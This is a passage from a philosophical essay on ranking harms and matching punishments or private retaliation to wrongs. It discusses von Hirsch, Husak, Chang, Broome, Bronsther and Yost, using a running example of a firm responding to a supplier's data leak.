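Humiliation and loss of privacy can't reach level 1, because people can survive both. The assessor considers how a crime affects the victim's life over about a year, since considering only a day would exaggerate the harm of most crimes and considering a decade would understate it. Von Hirsch and Jareborg used only four levels because people can tell four apart fairly easily, whereas a scale with 100 levels would look more precise than it was.

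A burglar ransacks a home, and an attacker leaves his victim with bruises and cuts that don't need hospital treatment. The burglary does not affect physical integrity. If the burglar takes a television and some jewelry, the material loss might reach level 4, but von Hirsch and Jareborg put the intrusion on privacy at level 2. If the most deeply affected interest sets the band, the burglary belongs in band II. The assault mainly affects physical integrity, and they doubt that this harm reaches even level 4 over a year, so the assault belongs in band V unless it was also humiliating.

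The burglary therefore comes out as much more harmful. The order of the two crimes might well reverse if harm were judged by its effect on the victim's day instead of the victim's year. The order also depends on details of the crime. Von Hirsch and Jareborg put the loss of privacy at only level 4 if the burglar leaves the house tidy.

Burton concedes that the list of interests is incomplete and has no theory behind it. She also found that the bands were too coarse for the cases she cared about. She applied the method to photographing a child in a public park, photographing a topless bather on a public beach, filming up a woman's skirt in a shopping center and photographing a housemate in the shower. All four came out at level 4, although she had expected the last two to be worse. Queensland, New South Wales, New Zealand and Canada all criminalized photographing the housemate, but none criminalized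 photographing the child or the bather.

Two harms in the same band need not be equally bad, so a firm that treated them as equal would sometimes choose the worse response.

The method rates the effect on one typical person, so in the supplier case a leak that exposes 50 customers falls in the same band as one that exposes 20. The firm can still rank the larger leak as worse without measuring anything, because the same harm to more people is worse if nothing else differs. But it can't tell whether 50 harms in band IV are worse than a single harm in band II without knowing how far apart the bands are.

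Harm is also only one part of a wrong's seriousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's question of whether negligently causing the destruction of a city is worse than intentionally wounding one policeman. The negligent act does vastly more harm, but the intentional one is more culpable. Ranking acts by harm and by culpability shows which is worse only when the two rankings agree.

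### Matching punishments to crimes

A legislature could rank every crime and every punishment perfectly and still fine murderers $100, as in the earlier example of the two legal systems. This is the anchoring problem, and it remains even when the penalties are spaced correctly, as two hypothetical penalty scales show.

| Crime | Mild scale | Harsh scale |
|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | 1 month | 10 months |
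| Burglary | 6 months | 5 years |
| Armed robbery | 2 years | 20 years |

Both sentencing scales give the worse crime the longer sentence. Their relative spacing is also the same if severity is proportional to sentence length, because each harsh sentence is ten times as long as the mild one for the same crime. To choose between them, the legislature therefore needs some link between the seriousness of crimes and the severity of punishments, which better measurement of each on its own scale would not provide.

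Von Hirsch accepts much of this. He thinks the amount of punishment that expresses a given amount of blame is partly a convention, so a legislature that cuts every sentence in proportion may only be changing the convention. On his account, nobody can perceive the one right sentence for armed robbery because the answer depends on where the legislature has anchored the scale and what it prescribes for other crimes. Once the legislature has fixed the anchors, it is unfair for a judge to give some robbers short terms and others long ones for equally serious robberies.

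Berman reports Nicola Lacey and Hanna Pickard's complaint that a purely comparative principle cannot limit punishment. A legislature could adopt the harsh scale, multiply every sentence by ten again, and still satisfy the principle.

Von Hirsch tries to narrow the range of acceptable penalties from both ends. He argues that as penalties rise, the law relies less on the message that crime is wrong and more on bare threats, like a stick raised to a dog. When Jareborg asked whether humanity rather than justice sets the upper limits, von Hirsch replied that drastic penalties for lesser crimes are undeserved as well as inhumane. He is more tentative about lower limits. He imagines a society where people are almost never violent but steal whenever they can, and where the penalty for stealing is a fine. A somewhat larger penalty for violence might satisfy ordinal proportionality, but he suggests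 that violent crimes may call for at least some confinement to convey how bad they are.

These arguments rule out extreme punishments but don't determine which scale to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes fixing the sentences for a few crimes as anchor points, then using ordinal proportionality to fill in the rest. If a jurisdiction settles on one month for shoplifting and two years for armed robbery, the sentence for burglary has to fall between them, roughly where its seriousness relative to the other two would place it. Another jurisdiction could choose different anchors without making a mistake.

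A private retaliator is in a weaker position than a court because no legislature has set penalties for it to use as reference points. A firm might think a leak by its supplier calls for withholding $10,000, while the supplier thinks it calls for a stern letter. Even if they agreed completely about which wrongs are worse and which responses are harsher, neither could use those rankings to show whether withholding the money was an overreaction.

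The rule of an eye for an eye avoids the need for anchors by making the punishment resemble the crime. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is too lenient with a thief who only has to give up the $10 he stole, and it would require the state to torture torturers. Kant applied the rule to theft by arguing that the thief should lose all rights to property, which is too harsh because it leaves him dependent on the state and close to a slave.

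A retaliator who only wants to do less harm than the original wrong faces an easier problem. They need a single ranking of wrongs and responses, which the living-standard method could supply, at least for harms to individuals. Von Hirsch recommends the method for penalties as well as crimes, arguing that both affect how well a typical person lives. If a wrong falls in band II and a response in band III, the response is less harmful. This sets an upper limit on retaliation but doesn't identify the right response within that limit. Von Hirsch denies that punishment should equal the harm of the crime, so he doesn't use the method to match punishments to crimes.

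### Whether different punishments have a common measure

The argument so far has assumed that people can rank the punishments, but Husak argues in *The Metric of Punishment Severity* that this may be impossible. A dieter can compare ice cream with pasta because both contain calories. Husak looks for something that would play the same role for punishments and doesn't find it.

In the 1980s the legal scholar Paul Robinson proposed "sanction units", with one unit equal to either two weeks in prison or 160 hours of community service. He admitted that such values were informed speculation. A survey asking people which penalty they would rather undergo might instead provide exchange rates between penalties, just as traders can exchange shekels for pounds without reducing either to a third currency. But people differ on whether they would rather take ten lashes or pay $1,000. Averaging their answers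 gives an exchange rate, and Husak asks why an average should determine how severely one particular person has suffered. He makes the same objection to von Hirsch's typical offender.

Husak's examples show why it's hard to choose between an objective measure of a punishment's severity and one that includes the offender's experience. A man seven feet tall and a man five feet tall don't suffer equally in a cell six feet high, which suggests that experience matters. But a prisoner who sleeps through much of her sentence has presumably not been punished less than one who lies awake. Husak thinks intuitions about such cases are too mixed to settle the question.

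Day fines are a workable compromise, at least for money. The court first assigns a number of units according to the seriousness of the crime, then sets the value of each unit according to the offender's income or wealth. For a ten-unit crime, someone whose unit is worth $20 pays $200 and someone whose unit is worth $500 pays $5,000. A firm deciding how much to withhold from a supplier could similarly consider how much $10,000 matters to that supplier.

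Husak considers another problem harder than any of these. He holds that punishment has two components, the deprivation it imposes and the censure it expresses, which is meant to stigmatize the offender. Suppose Peter suffers a great deprivation but little stigma, while Paul suffers a small deprivation but great stigma. Even with a perfect measure of each component, a judge would need a common scale to say which man was punished more severely overall, and Husak suspects that there is none. Jailing Henry David Thoreau, for example, deprived him of liberty without shaming him, because he thought prison was the honorable place for a just man under a government that imprisons people unjustly.

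The firm has the same difficulty comparing two of its options. Withholding $10,000 mostly costs the supplier money, while a public warning also damages the supplier's reputation with everyone who reads it. The firm could know the exact cost of each and still be unable to say which was harsher.

Defenders of the living-standard method can reply that it already covers both components, since freedom from humiliation is one of its four interests. An assessor could put Peter's deprivation at level 2 and Paul's humiliation at level 3, and conclude that Peter had the worse punishment. But to assign those levels, the assessor would have to decide how much humiliation is as bad as a given amount of deprivation. Husak thinks nobody knows how to make that comparison, and the method supplies no basis for it.

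Husak's own position seems to need some trade-off of this kind. He points out that a man who commits indecent exposure often suffers more stigma than a burglar, although burglary is the more serious crime. He argues that when stigma exceeds what someone deserves, the court has a good reason to reduce the deprivation. A judge who accepts this knows in which direction to adjust the sentence, but can't work out by how much without an exchange rate between stigma and deprivation.

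His argument also leaves many rankings intact. Life in prison without parole is clearly more severe than probation, and any punishment that is worse than another in both components is worse overall. The problem arises only when the components conflict. In those cases, Husak advises keeping the principle of proportionality but giving it less weight, so that a sentence can depend more on other considerations, including its effects on other people. A retaliator could follow the same advice. If the firm can't tell whether the warning or the withheld payment is harsher, it can ask which is more likely to hurt the supplier's employees.

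### What a ranking is enough for

A ranking can do two of the four tasks that a measure of badness might have to perform. It can identify the least bad response when outcomes are certain, and it can show whether a response is less bad than the original wrong, if it includes both. It can't show that a response is half as bad, since a harm in band IV isn't half of a harm in band II.

When outcomes are uncertain, ranking them by badness is enough to rank the responses only in some cases. Suppose two responses could each turn out mild, moderate or severe. The chances of these outcomes are 70%, 20% and 10% for the first response, and 50%, 30% and 20% for the second. The first is less likely to be moderate or worse (30% against 50%) and less likely to be severe (10% against 20%). Its expected badness is therefore lower whatever numbers the agent assigns to the outcomes, as long as worse outcomes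 get higher numbers.

Most choices are harder. If one response is more likely than another to turn out mild but also more likely to turn out severe, which is better depends on how far apart the outcomes are in badness, as in the case of the doctor with three treatments.

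## The view that many harms cannot be ranked at all

Even a simple ranking assumes that, of any two harmful acts, either one is worse or both are equally bad. Many philosophers deny that this is true of every pair of options. They often call the exceptions "incommensurable," but define the word differently. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, apply it to any pair in which neither option is determinately better and the two are not determinately equal, whatever the explanation. Ruth Chang applies it to options that share no cardinal scale, which people might still be able to rank.

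If such pairs are common, retaliators lack a complete ranking of wrongs as well as the distances between them. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, points out that even an ordinal measure cannot represent incommensurable options. Any number for the firm's public warning would have to be higher than, lower than or the same as the number for withholding payment, and each would misrepresent how the two compare.

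### The small-improvement argument

The most influential argument for incommensurability goes back to work on preferences in the 1950s. To apply it to the supplier case, suppose the firm knows exactly what two of its responses would do. Publishing the warning would cost the supplier $6,000 in lost orders and damage its reputation for a year. Withholding payment would cost it $10,000 and leave its reputation intact. The figures are fixed here because the firm couldn't predict the warning's cost in the original example, and that uncertainty alone might have made the comparison hard.

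The argument has five steps:

1. Withholding $10,000 is not worse than publishing the warning, and publishing the warning is not worse than withholding $10,000.
2. Withholding $9,800 is less bad than withholding $10,000.
3. Withholding $9,800 is still not less bad than publishing the warning.
4. If withholding $10,000 and publishing the warning were equally bad, withholding $9,800 would be less bad than the warning.
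5. So the two responses are not equally bad, and neither is worse than the other.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for whether two options are incommensurate. They are if neither is better and someone could improve one of them without making it better than the other. Lengths don't work this way, because if two planks are equally long, sawing an inch off one makes it shorter than the other.

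The conclusion follows from the steps before it, so anyone who rejects it has to deny that the comparisons are as they seem. A larger change would make the comparison clear. Withholding $500 is plainly milder than the warning, and withholding $100,000, if the firm owed that much, would be plainly harsher. For a range of sums in between, careful people can't say which response is worse, and philosophers disagree about why.

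### Incomparability, parity, vagueness and ignorance

Raz takes the result at face value and holds that the options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. He adds that some relationships partly consist in refusing certain trades, so a person who would exchange time with a spouse for money doesn't fully have the relationship that makes the time valuable. This could matter to someone deciding whether to retaliate by ending a friendship. It matters less to the firm, because companies put a price on reputation whenever they buy a brand.

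Chang thinks the options can still be compared. Suppose the firm first considers withholding $100,000, which is worse than the warning and so comparable with it, and then lowers the sum by $100 at a time. Chang holds that such a small change in a single respect can't turn two comparable options into incomparable ones. After 900 reductions the sum is $10,000, so withholding $10,000 must be comparable with the warning too. Since neither is worse and they aren't equally bad, she concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, parity. In her terms, the difference between them has a size but doesn't favor either.

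Luke Elson and others have questioned this chaining argument. One reason for doubt is that the same reasoning may also support false conclusions. It also seems plausible that reducing the amount withheld by $100 can't turn a response that is worse than the warning into one that isn't. If so, withholding $10,000 would be worse than the warning after the same 900 steps, and withholding nothing would be worse after another 100.

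Wlodek Rabinowicz holds that two options are on a par if a person may reasonably prefer either one. This explanation of parity does not rely on a chain of comparisons. Two directors of the firm could then disagree about whether the warning is worse without either being mistaken.

John Broome thinks the difficulty is vagueness. "Worse" has borderline cases, just as "red" does among reddish-orange shades. On the theory he uses, a vague word can be made precise in several ways, called sharpenings, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. In the firm's case, each sharpening could be an exchange rate between reputation and money. Suppose any value from $2,000 to $9,000 for a year of damaged reputation is acceptable.

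| Value of the damaged reputation | Total badness of the warning | Withholding $9,800 | Withholding $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $8,000 | Worse than the warning | Worse than the warning |
| $3,900 | $9,900 | Less bad | Worse |
| $4,000 | $10,000 | Less bad | Equally bad |
| $9,000 | $15,000 | Less bad | Less bad |

Each exchange rate gives a complete ranking, but the ranking changes with the rate. So it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that withholding $10,000 is worse than the warning. On this view, the small-improvement argument fails because its first and third steps are not definitely true.

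Donald Regan has proposed an explanation in which one of the exchange rates is correct but nobody knows which. Andersson and Herlitz object that studying the options further or consulting experts doesn't help. That is weak evidence against Regan, since some facts may be impossible to discover. But it does mean the firm can't expect to solve its problem by gathering more information about the supplier.

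The legal scholar Jacob Bronsther also thinks vagueness is the explanation. In *Vague Comparisons and Proportional Sentencing* (2019), he adds that it makes little practical difference whether vagueness comes from imprecise meanings or from ignorance, because in both cases the firm can do better than choose at random. If the vagueness comes from imprecise meanings, the firm can look for the weighting that best captures what a word such as "harm" means. If it comes from ignorance, a good argument for one weighting is evidence that it is correct.

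Chang objects that if hard comparisons were only vague, they would be too easy to settle. If it is vague whether an actor is bald, people can agree to call him bald, and nothing remains to find out. But if the firm stipulates that a year of damaged reputation counts as $3,000, the supplier can still ask whether it is that bad. Bronsther's account suggests the reply that some weightings are better supported than others, so an arbitrary stipulation leaves open whether the firm picked a good one. This reply works only where arguments favor some weightings. If several are equally well supported, the supplier's question has no answer on the vagueness view, and Chang would say it still needs one.

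### Whether vagueness rules out incomparability

These explanations might be combined. Perhaps some sums are incomparable with the warning, and the range of such sums has vague edges. Broome once argued that this is impossible, using what he called the collapsing principle. Applied to badness, it holds that

*if X is definitely not worse than Y, but Y is not definitely not worse than X, then Y is definitely worse than X.*

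Suppose that withholding any sum between $8,000 and $20,000 is incomparable with publishing the warning. Suppose also that between $20,000 and $25,000, it is vague whether withholding the money is worse than the warning or still incomparable with it. At $22,000, it is definitely false that the warning is worse, but not definitely false that withholding the money is worse. The principle then implies that withholding $22,000 is definitely worse than the warning, which contradicts the assumption that this was vague.

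The same reasoning applies to every sum in the vague band. An incomparable range would therefore need sharp boundaries, where one extra cent could make an incomparable response definitely worse. Nobody thinks "worse" is that precise. If the principle is true, there is no incomparable range, only vagueness.

The collapsing principle is attractive because, in the cases it covers, there is some reason to call one option worse and no reason to call the other worse. But Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* gives a counterexample, which Broome recounts in his chapter for Andersson and Herlitz. Elson prefers to take his holidays in large countries, but has no preference among large countries or among countries that aren't large. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case.

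Ireland is definitely not better than France as a destination, but France might be better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better. This requires France to be definitely large. France is also definitely not better than China, but China might be better than France, so the principle implies that China is definitely better. This requires France to be definitely not large, which contradicts the first requirement.

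Broome now accepts that this shows the principle isn't universally true, but he thinks it may still hold in ordinary cases, since he knows of no natural property that works like Elson's contrived one. Legal categories can work like Elson's property, however. Suppose a rule sorts harms only into "serious" and "lesser" and treats all harms in a category alike. A harm on the borderline would produce the same contradiction as the France case. Anyone who ranks responses by broad bands of harm, as von Hirsch and Jareborg do, therefore can't rely on the principle.

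Other philosophers have tried to refute or repair the principle. Erik Carlson had already called it dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004). Herlitz and Andersson (2018) proposed a weaker version, which implies only that Y is definitely at least as bad as X. Elson's example does not refute this version, and it still rules out incomparability, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it. Rabinowicz has built a formal model in which vagueness and incommensurability coexist.

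Hard comparisons may still involve only vagueness, even though the principle fails. Elson himself holds that view and defends it without the principle in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*. But Broome no longer has a proof that the firm's comparison couldn't be both vague and a case of incomparability or parity.

### Whether a forced choice reveals a ranking

Someone might object that the firm has to do something. If it withholds the money, it has apparently shown that it considers this less bad than publishing the warning. Every agent that acts would then have a ranking, even if philosophers deny that the harms can be ranked.

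Bronsther agrees that imagining a forced choice can be informative, because people constantly choose between options that they can't rank. Someone who can't decide between basketball and a novel picks one because doing either is better than doing neither, and this reason explains the choice without a ranking. Broome makes a similar point with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. A rational donkey would eat one without having to believe that it was better.

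A series of choices provides a better test, because choices that reflect a ranking must be consistent with each other. Suppose that on Monday the firm can publish the warning or withhold $9,800, and it decides to publish. On Tuesday, before publishing, it learns that it can no longer withhold part of the bill but can withhold the full $10,000. It changes its mind and withholds $10,000, when it could have withheld $9,800, which everyone agrees is milder. If each choice reflected a ranking, the warning would be less bad than withholding $9,800, and withholding $10,000 would be less bad than the warning. But withholding $9,800 is less bad than withholding $10,000, so the supposed ranking is circular.

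Broome discusses a case with the same structure, based on Jean-Paul Sartre's account of a student in wartime France who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French in Britain. In Broome's version, the student turns down a fairly safe route to Britain and accepts a more dangerous one the next day. If staying is incomparable with both routes, each choice was permissible, and it is hard to say where he went wrong.

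Broome thinks vagueness explains this better. If the damage to the supplier's reputation counts for more than $3,800, the warning is worse than withholding $9,800, so the firm's Monday choice was a mistake. If it counts for $3,800 or less, the warning is less bad than withholding $10,000, so the firm's Tuesday choice was a mistake. The firm therefore definitely made a mistake, though it may be indeterminate on which day.

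An agent could avoid such circles by adopting an exchange rate and keeping to it. Chang thinks that people facing hard choices can give themselves new reasons by committing themselves to something. But she allows that they can also drift into an option, so a choice by itself doesn't prove that they made a commitment.

Even perfectly consistent choices are not enough to support the practical reply, because they show what exchange rate a firm uses between harms but not whether that rate is right. One firm might always count a year of damaged reputation as $3,000, and another might always count it as $8,000. An observer could reconstruct a complete ranking from each firm's choices, but the first firm would rank withholding $10,000 as worse than the warning, and the second would rank it as less bad.

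Inferring a person's well-being from their preferences raises a similar problem. In *What do we need from an account of lex talionis?*, Bennett (2026) discusses Christopher Lewis's observation that most people serving life sentences would not choose death instead. Lewis denies that this settles which punishment is worse for them, and Bennett agrees that the preferences people reveal are not always a good guide to their well-being.

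### Why a crime and a punishment are especially hard to compare

The firm's warning and its withheld payment harm the same company, but a retaliator judging whether a response is less bad than the original wrong often has to compare different harms to different people. Bronsther argues that comparing a crime with a punishment is "remarkably vague."

The comparison has the same structure as the small-improvement argument. Suppose three years in prison seems neither worse nor less bad than what a robber did to his victim. Taking a week off the sentence wouldn't make it seem less bad than the robbery, and taking off a month might not either.

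Bronsther traces the extra vagueness to "injuriousness," the quality by which people compare a crime with a punishment. It is made up of several values, each made up of several more. These values also depend on one another, so a person can't weigh each one separately and add up the results. For example, losing one's privacy may be much worse for someone who is also being humiliated.

Layers increase the vagueness, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose reasonable people give reputation a weight from 1 to 3 when judging how badly a company has been harmed, and give customers' trust a weight from 1 to 3 when judging damage to reputation. The weight of customers' trust in the overall harm could then range from 1 to 9. The range may be wider still if these weights also change with the other harms involved.

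Lewis is more optimistic. According to Bennett, Lewis takes the harm that a crime risked and multiplies it by three numbers between 0 and 1, for the probability of the harm, the offender's control and the badness of his motive. The punishment should then reduce the offender's well-being by the resulting amount. Lewis calculates that 40 years in a US prison is not too lenient for murder, and that time served for other crimes should fall by a factor of ten or more.

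Bennett accepts that control and wickedness come in degrees but doubts that anyone can place them accurately on a numerical scale. He also notes that the amount of harm an act risked may be indeterminate. The harm a crime does can depend on things outside the offender's control. For example, a rape may do more harm where medical care is poor and people stigmatize victims, but this doesn't make the rapist more culpable.

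Lewis's method could still be useful with rough figures. Suppose the supplier's leak was certain to cost $40,000, its control was between 0.8 and 1, and the badness of its motive was between 0.4 and 0.8. Leaving aside the exposed customers, a matching response would cost the supplier between $12,800 and $32,000. Withholding $10,000 is below this range, so it isn't excessive by this standard. A response that costs $20,000 may or may not be excessive. Including the customers would require putting a price on their exposure, which would widen the range further.

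Bronsther uses burglary sentences to show how much actual penalties can differ. The 2016 US Sentencing Guidelines recommended between 24 and 210 months in prison for burgling a home, depending on factors such as the offender's record, the value of the loss and whether he had a weapon. In Sweden, ordinary theft carried at most two years. Theft that the court considered "gross," partly because the thief had broken into a home, carried six months to six years. The US maximum was almost three times the Swedish maximum for gross theft, and the US minimum was four times the Swedish minimum.

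This contrast fits Bronsther's claim but doesn't prove it. Each range covers burglaries of very different gravity, and both countries may have aims besides giving offenders what they deserve. One of them may also be mistaken. Still, it is hard to name a fact about burglary or imprisonment that either legislature could use to determine which sentences match the crime.

Bronsther contrasts this with uncertainty about deterrence. Criminologists are slowly making progress on the empirical question of how severe a penalty has to be to prevent a given number of burglaries, but no experiment could show how many months in prison are as bad as a burglary. He suspects that criminologists who cared only about deterrence would propose a narrower range of sentences than retributivists do, although he hasn't surveyed them. A firm that retaliates to deter may similarly find it easier to learn how much retaliation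 is enough to deter than how much would be as bad as the leak.

He concludes that many different sentences for the same crime are "not undeserved," and that retributivists can justify only the least harmful of them.

In *The Chimera of Proportionality*, Lacey and Pickard (2015) doubt that proportionality can limit punishment by itself. They argue that no natural relation makes a particular penalty match a particular crime, so proportionality affects practice only where people agree on what counts as a match or an institution enforces one. In early modern England, a rigid social hierarchy, religious authority and shared symbols made branding and maiming seem fitting. Thomas Jefferson's 1778 bill on crimes and punishments would have required that anyone who maliciously maimed another person be maimed in the same way. If the offender lacked that body part, the jury was to choose another "of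 at least equal value," but the bill gave jurors no method for deciding which parts were equal.

Lacey and Pickard also compare countries that adopted desert-based sentencing from the 1970s on. Many supporters expected it to restrain punishment, but imprisonment rose steeply in the United States and in England and Wales. It rose less in Sweden and the other Nordic countries. Lacey and Pickard attribute the difference largely to institutions that encourage citizens to reconcile. However, the countries also differed in crime, public opinion and penal traditions, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how much independent influence desert theory had. The comparison supports a more modest conclusion, that a commitment to proportionality is not enough to keep punishments low.

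If many harms cannot be ranked, the parties to a dispute can still sometimes agree on how each may retaliate. The firm and its supplier could have signed a contract listing what each might withhold after a breach. The contract would also have given them a fixed reference point, which private retaliators usually lack. But it would have settled only what the firm was entitled to do, not which act was worse.

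### What can still be ranked

Some comparisons are still clear, because when acts differ enough in severity, every reasonable way of weighing the harms ranks them the same. Bronsther quotes the philosopher Antony Duff's examples of five years in prison for a parking offense and a $10 fine for a brutal murder. Both punishments are grossly disproportionate, and people can see this without agreeing on how to weigh the harms.

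If people agree on a range of weights, they can work out how far apart two options must be to be ranked. Suppose a year of damaged reputation counts for between $2,000 and $9,000, so that publishing the warning is as bad as withholding some sum between $8,000 and $15,000. Withholding less than $8,000 is then definitely milder than publishing the warning, and withholding more than $15,000 is definitely harsher.

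Ranking options by dominance requires less agreement, because the firm only has to know that reputational damage is bad, not how bad. Withholding $6,000 would cost the supplier as much as the warning would, but it wouldn't damage the supplier's reputation, so it does less harm however bad that damage is. This holds whether the harder comparisons are cases of incomparability, parity, vagueness or ignorance.

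In the original example, the complaint dominates both the withheld payment and the leak, and the withheld payment dominates the leak. Dominance can't rank the warning against any of the other three. If the warning cost the supplier $5,000 and the complaint cost $8,000, the warning would be cheaper but harder to reverse. If the warning cost $30,000 and the leak $20,000, the warning would cost the supplier more, but the leak would expose 50 people. Most people would probably still consider the leak worse, because $10,000 is small compared with that exposure. Only the comparison between the warning and the withheld payment is likely to stay hard.

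Dominance also depends on which respects the firm counts. If it counts the broken promise to pay as well as the harm, withholding $6,000 no longer dominates the warning. Two responses can conflict in each respect that the firm adds, so the firm can rank fewer pairs by dominance as its description of the options becomes more complete.

When some pairs of responses can't be ranked, a least-bad rule can fail to select anything, because there may be no response that is at least as good as all the others. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker standard, which lets a person choose any option as long as no available option is better. Suppose the firm has no arbitrator to complain to, doing nothing would not serve its aim, and its remaining choices are to publish the warning, withhold $9,800, withhold $10,000 or leak the files. Sen's standard excludes the leak and withholding $10,000, because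 withholding $9,800 is less bad than either. It permits both the warning and withholding $9,800, and gives the firm no reason to prefer one to the other. Chang doubts that meeting this standard is enough to make a choice rational.

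## Choosing the milder response when the comparison is unclear

Sen's standard leaves the firm free to publish the warning or withhold $9,800. Some theorists of punishment favor a stricter rule when the comparison is unclear. They argue that if a court can't tell which of several punishments fits a crime, it should impose the mildest.

### Punishments that are not undeserved

The best-known version of this view comes from the legal scholar Norval Morris, whose theory Yost (2021) compares with his own in *Lowering the Boom*. Morris, a "limiting retributivist", thought courts and legislatures can't work out exactly what an offender deserves because they lack what he and Michael Tonry called "moral calipers". He thought the best they can do is identify a broad range of punishments that are "not undeserved" and treat them all as equally proportionate. His principle of parsimony then requires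 the least severe punishment in that range that will serve the purposes of punishment.

Those purposes include deterrence and keeping dangerous people locked up. Suppose that anything from two to four years in prison is not undeserved for a certain burglary. A court following Morris would start at two years and could go up to three if two would not deter other burglars. It could not impose five, however useful that might be. Richard Frase, who developed the theory further, would start in the middle of the range.

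Bronsther draws a stricter conclusion, that retributivism can justify only the least harmful sentence in the range. One argument for it is that if neither two years nor four years is undeserved, desert gives the court no reason to prefer four. The extra two years would then harm the offender without any retributive purpose. A court could still appeal to deterrence, but Bronsther objects that the state would then be harming the offender to warn other people, for whose future crimes he isn't responsible.

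Many critics doubt that a range of deserved punishments restrains anyone, since people can stretch their idea of what an offender deserves. McLeod (2023), in *Preventing Undeserved Punishment*, blames this on asking what is deserved and what is useful at the same time. She cites a study by John Monahan and Mary Ruggiero, whose subjects thought an offender with a 20% chance of reoffending deserved slightly more than one to two years. They thought one with an 80% chance deserved almost five to six years, whether or not he had a criminal record. If desert depends only on the crime already committed, the subjects had let their worries about future crimes affect their judgments of desert. McLeod proposes that courts record the maximum deserved sentence first and consider usefulness only below that limit. The firm could likewise decide the most its supplier deserves to lose before asking how much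 loss would deter another leak.

### The Minimal Invasion Principle

Yost wants an argument for leniency that even a strict retributivist could accept. He thinks Morris's parsimony rests on the utilitarian idea that a state should achieve its ends as efficiently as possible, which won't persuade someone who believes that only desert should determine a sentence. His own argument starts from the Minimal Invasion Principle, under which authorities must choose the least invasive of several means to the same legitimate aim when it is clear which one that is. The principle comes from liberal political philosophy, which requires a state to justify every interference with people's freedom. When a milder means would work equally well, the extra interference from a harsher one achieves nothing, so the state has no justification for it.

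Yost writes about states, but a similar argument applies to private retaliation. The firm also needs a justification for harming its supplier, and it has none for harm that doesn't advance its aim.

In the simplest case, several sentences fit the crime equally well. Yost compares them to two shirts, one with slightly long sleeves and the other with a slightly tight collar. Neither fits better than the other, but a shirt several sizes too big doesn't fit at all. An offender might equally deserve five years in prison or four and a half, but not five months. Since five years and four and a half both achieve the aim of a proportionate sentence, the court must impose the shorter term.

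Yost also considers a judge who believes that one sentence fits best but doesn't know which. Suppose she is 90% confident that the best sentence is one of three and has no reason to favor any of them. Each then has a 30% chance of being the best, so she should choose the shortest.

The argument is less straightforward if she leans toward one sentence. Yost imagines a judge sentencing someone for aggravated battery, with these levels of confidence:

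| Sentence | Confidence that it fits best |
|---|---|
| 2 years 6 months | 25% |
| 2 years 9 months | 50% |
| 3 years | 15% |

The judge has a reason not to impose the shortest sentence, because she thinks the middle one is more likely to be right. But she would find it hard to say that two years and eight months fits any worse than two years and nine months. If she is indifferent between them, the principle requires the shorter one. She might also be indifferent to a sentence of two years and seven months. She will stop somewhere, but by then the sentence will be shorter than the one she first preferred.

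Yost thinks judges should often be indifferent in this way, partly because the law relies on distinctions that are hard to apply. In New York, recklessly creating a "substantial" risk of serious injury is a misdemeanor, and recklessly creating a "grave" risk of death can be a felony, but the penal law defines neither word. People are also bad at judging how confident they are. The judge Learned Hand said he couldn't tell the difference between proof on the balance of evidence and proof beyond a reasonable doubt, although the first requires just over 50% confidence and the second, on Yost's figure, at least 90%. If even Hand couldn't detect so large a gap, a judge shouldn't put much weight on a slight preference for one sentence over another. Yost allows that a judge who is justifiably 80% confident in one sentence might have no reason to choose a milder one.

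These arguments replace a hard comparison with an easier one. A judge may not know how many months in prison are as bad as a beating, but she can easily see that 32 months is milder than 33. Similarly, the firm may not know whether withholding $10,000 is as bad as the leak, but it knows that withholding $9,000 is milder than withholding $10,000.

The judge still has to compare punishments with the crime, at least roughly, to be confident that every sentence in her range fits it. A range from probation to 20 years would almost certainly include sentences that are far too lenient or too harsh. Yost cites a US federal law that usually limits the top of a guideline range to 25% or six months above the bottom, whichever is greater. If a range starts at 40 months, it can go no higher than 50, so an offender who gets the lowest sentence is spared ten months at most. When people are less sure what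 fits, the range is wider and the principle can reduce a sentence by more, but it is also harder to be confident that the lowest sentence belongs in the range.

### Why the rule needs an aim

Like any least-bad rule, the principle would always select doing nothing if it didn't require the response to achieve some aim. A response that fails to achieve the aim is not one of the alternatives. For Yost, the aim is a proportionate punishment, so letting someone who deserves several years in prison go free is not an option.

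Private retaliators can have many aims, and in the supplier case the choice of aim largely determines the response.

| What the firm wants to achieve | Listed response that could achieve it |
|---|---|
| An official finding that the supplier did wrong | Complain to an arbitrator |
| Recovering $10,000 of its loss | Withhold money the firm owes |
| Alerting the supplier's other clients | Publish a truthful warning |
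| Making the supplier suffer a leak of its own | Leak the supplier's files |

The last aim shows why the principle requires the aim to be legitimate. A retaliator who describes an aim narrowly enough can make any response the only way to achieve it, and therefore the least invasive. The principle can't rule out such aims by itself, so people who disagree about whether making a wrongdoer suffer is a legitimate aim will also disagree about which responses the principle allows.

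The principle is also designed for options that are equally likely to work. It clearly favors a milder response that is more likely to work than a harsher one, but it doesn't settle the choice when the harsher response is more likely to work. Suppose complaining to the arbitrator has a 60% chance of preventing another leak and withholding the payment has a 65% chance. The firm has to decide whether five percentage points are worth the additional harm. If it accepted any response with at least a 60% chance, it could choose the complaint, but a 61% threshold would require it to withhold the payment. To set the threshold sensibly, the firm would need some idea of how much worse the harsher response is, and the principle had seemed to make that kind of judgment unnecessary.

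### Whether small reductions slide to zero

A judge who is indifferent between 11 months in prison and a slightly shorter term may also be indifferent between that term and an even shorter one. Repeating this step would eventually take her to no prison at all. Similarly, a firm that started with $10,000 and lowered the sum by 1% at each step would reach about $3,660 after 100 steps and less than $100 after 460.

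Yost replies that a range with an unclear boundary still excludes some sentences. A judge can stop at a sentence she is confident is proportionate, without finding the exact point at which sentences stop being proportionate. Statutes also limit how lenient she can be, because they usually set a minimum.

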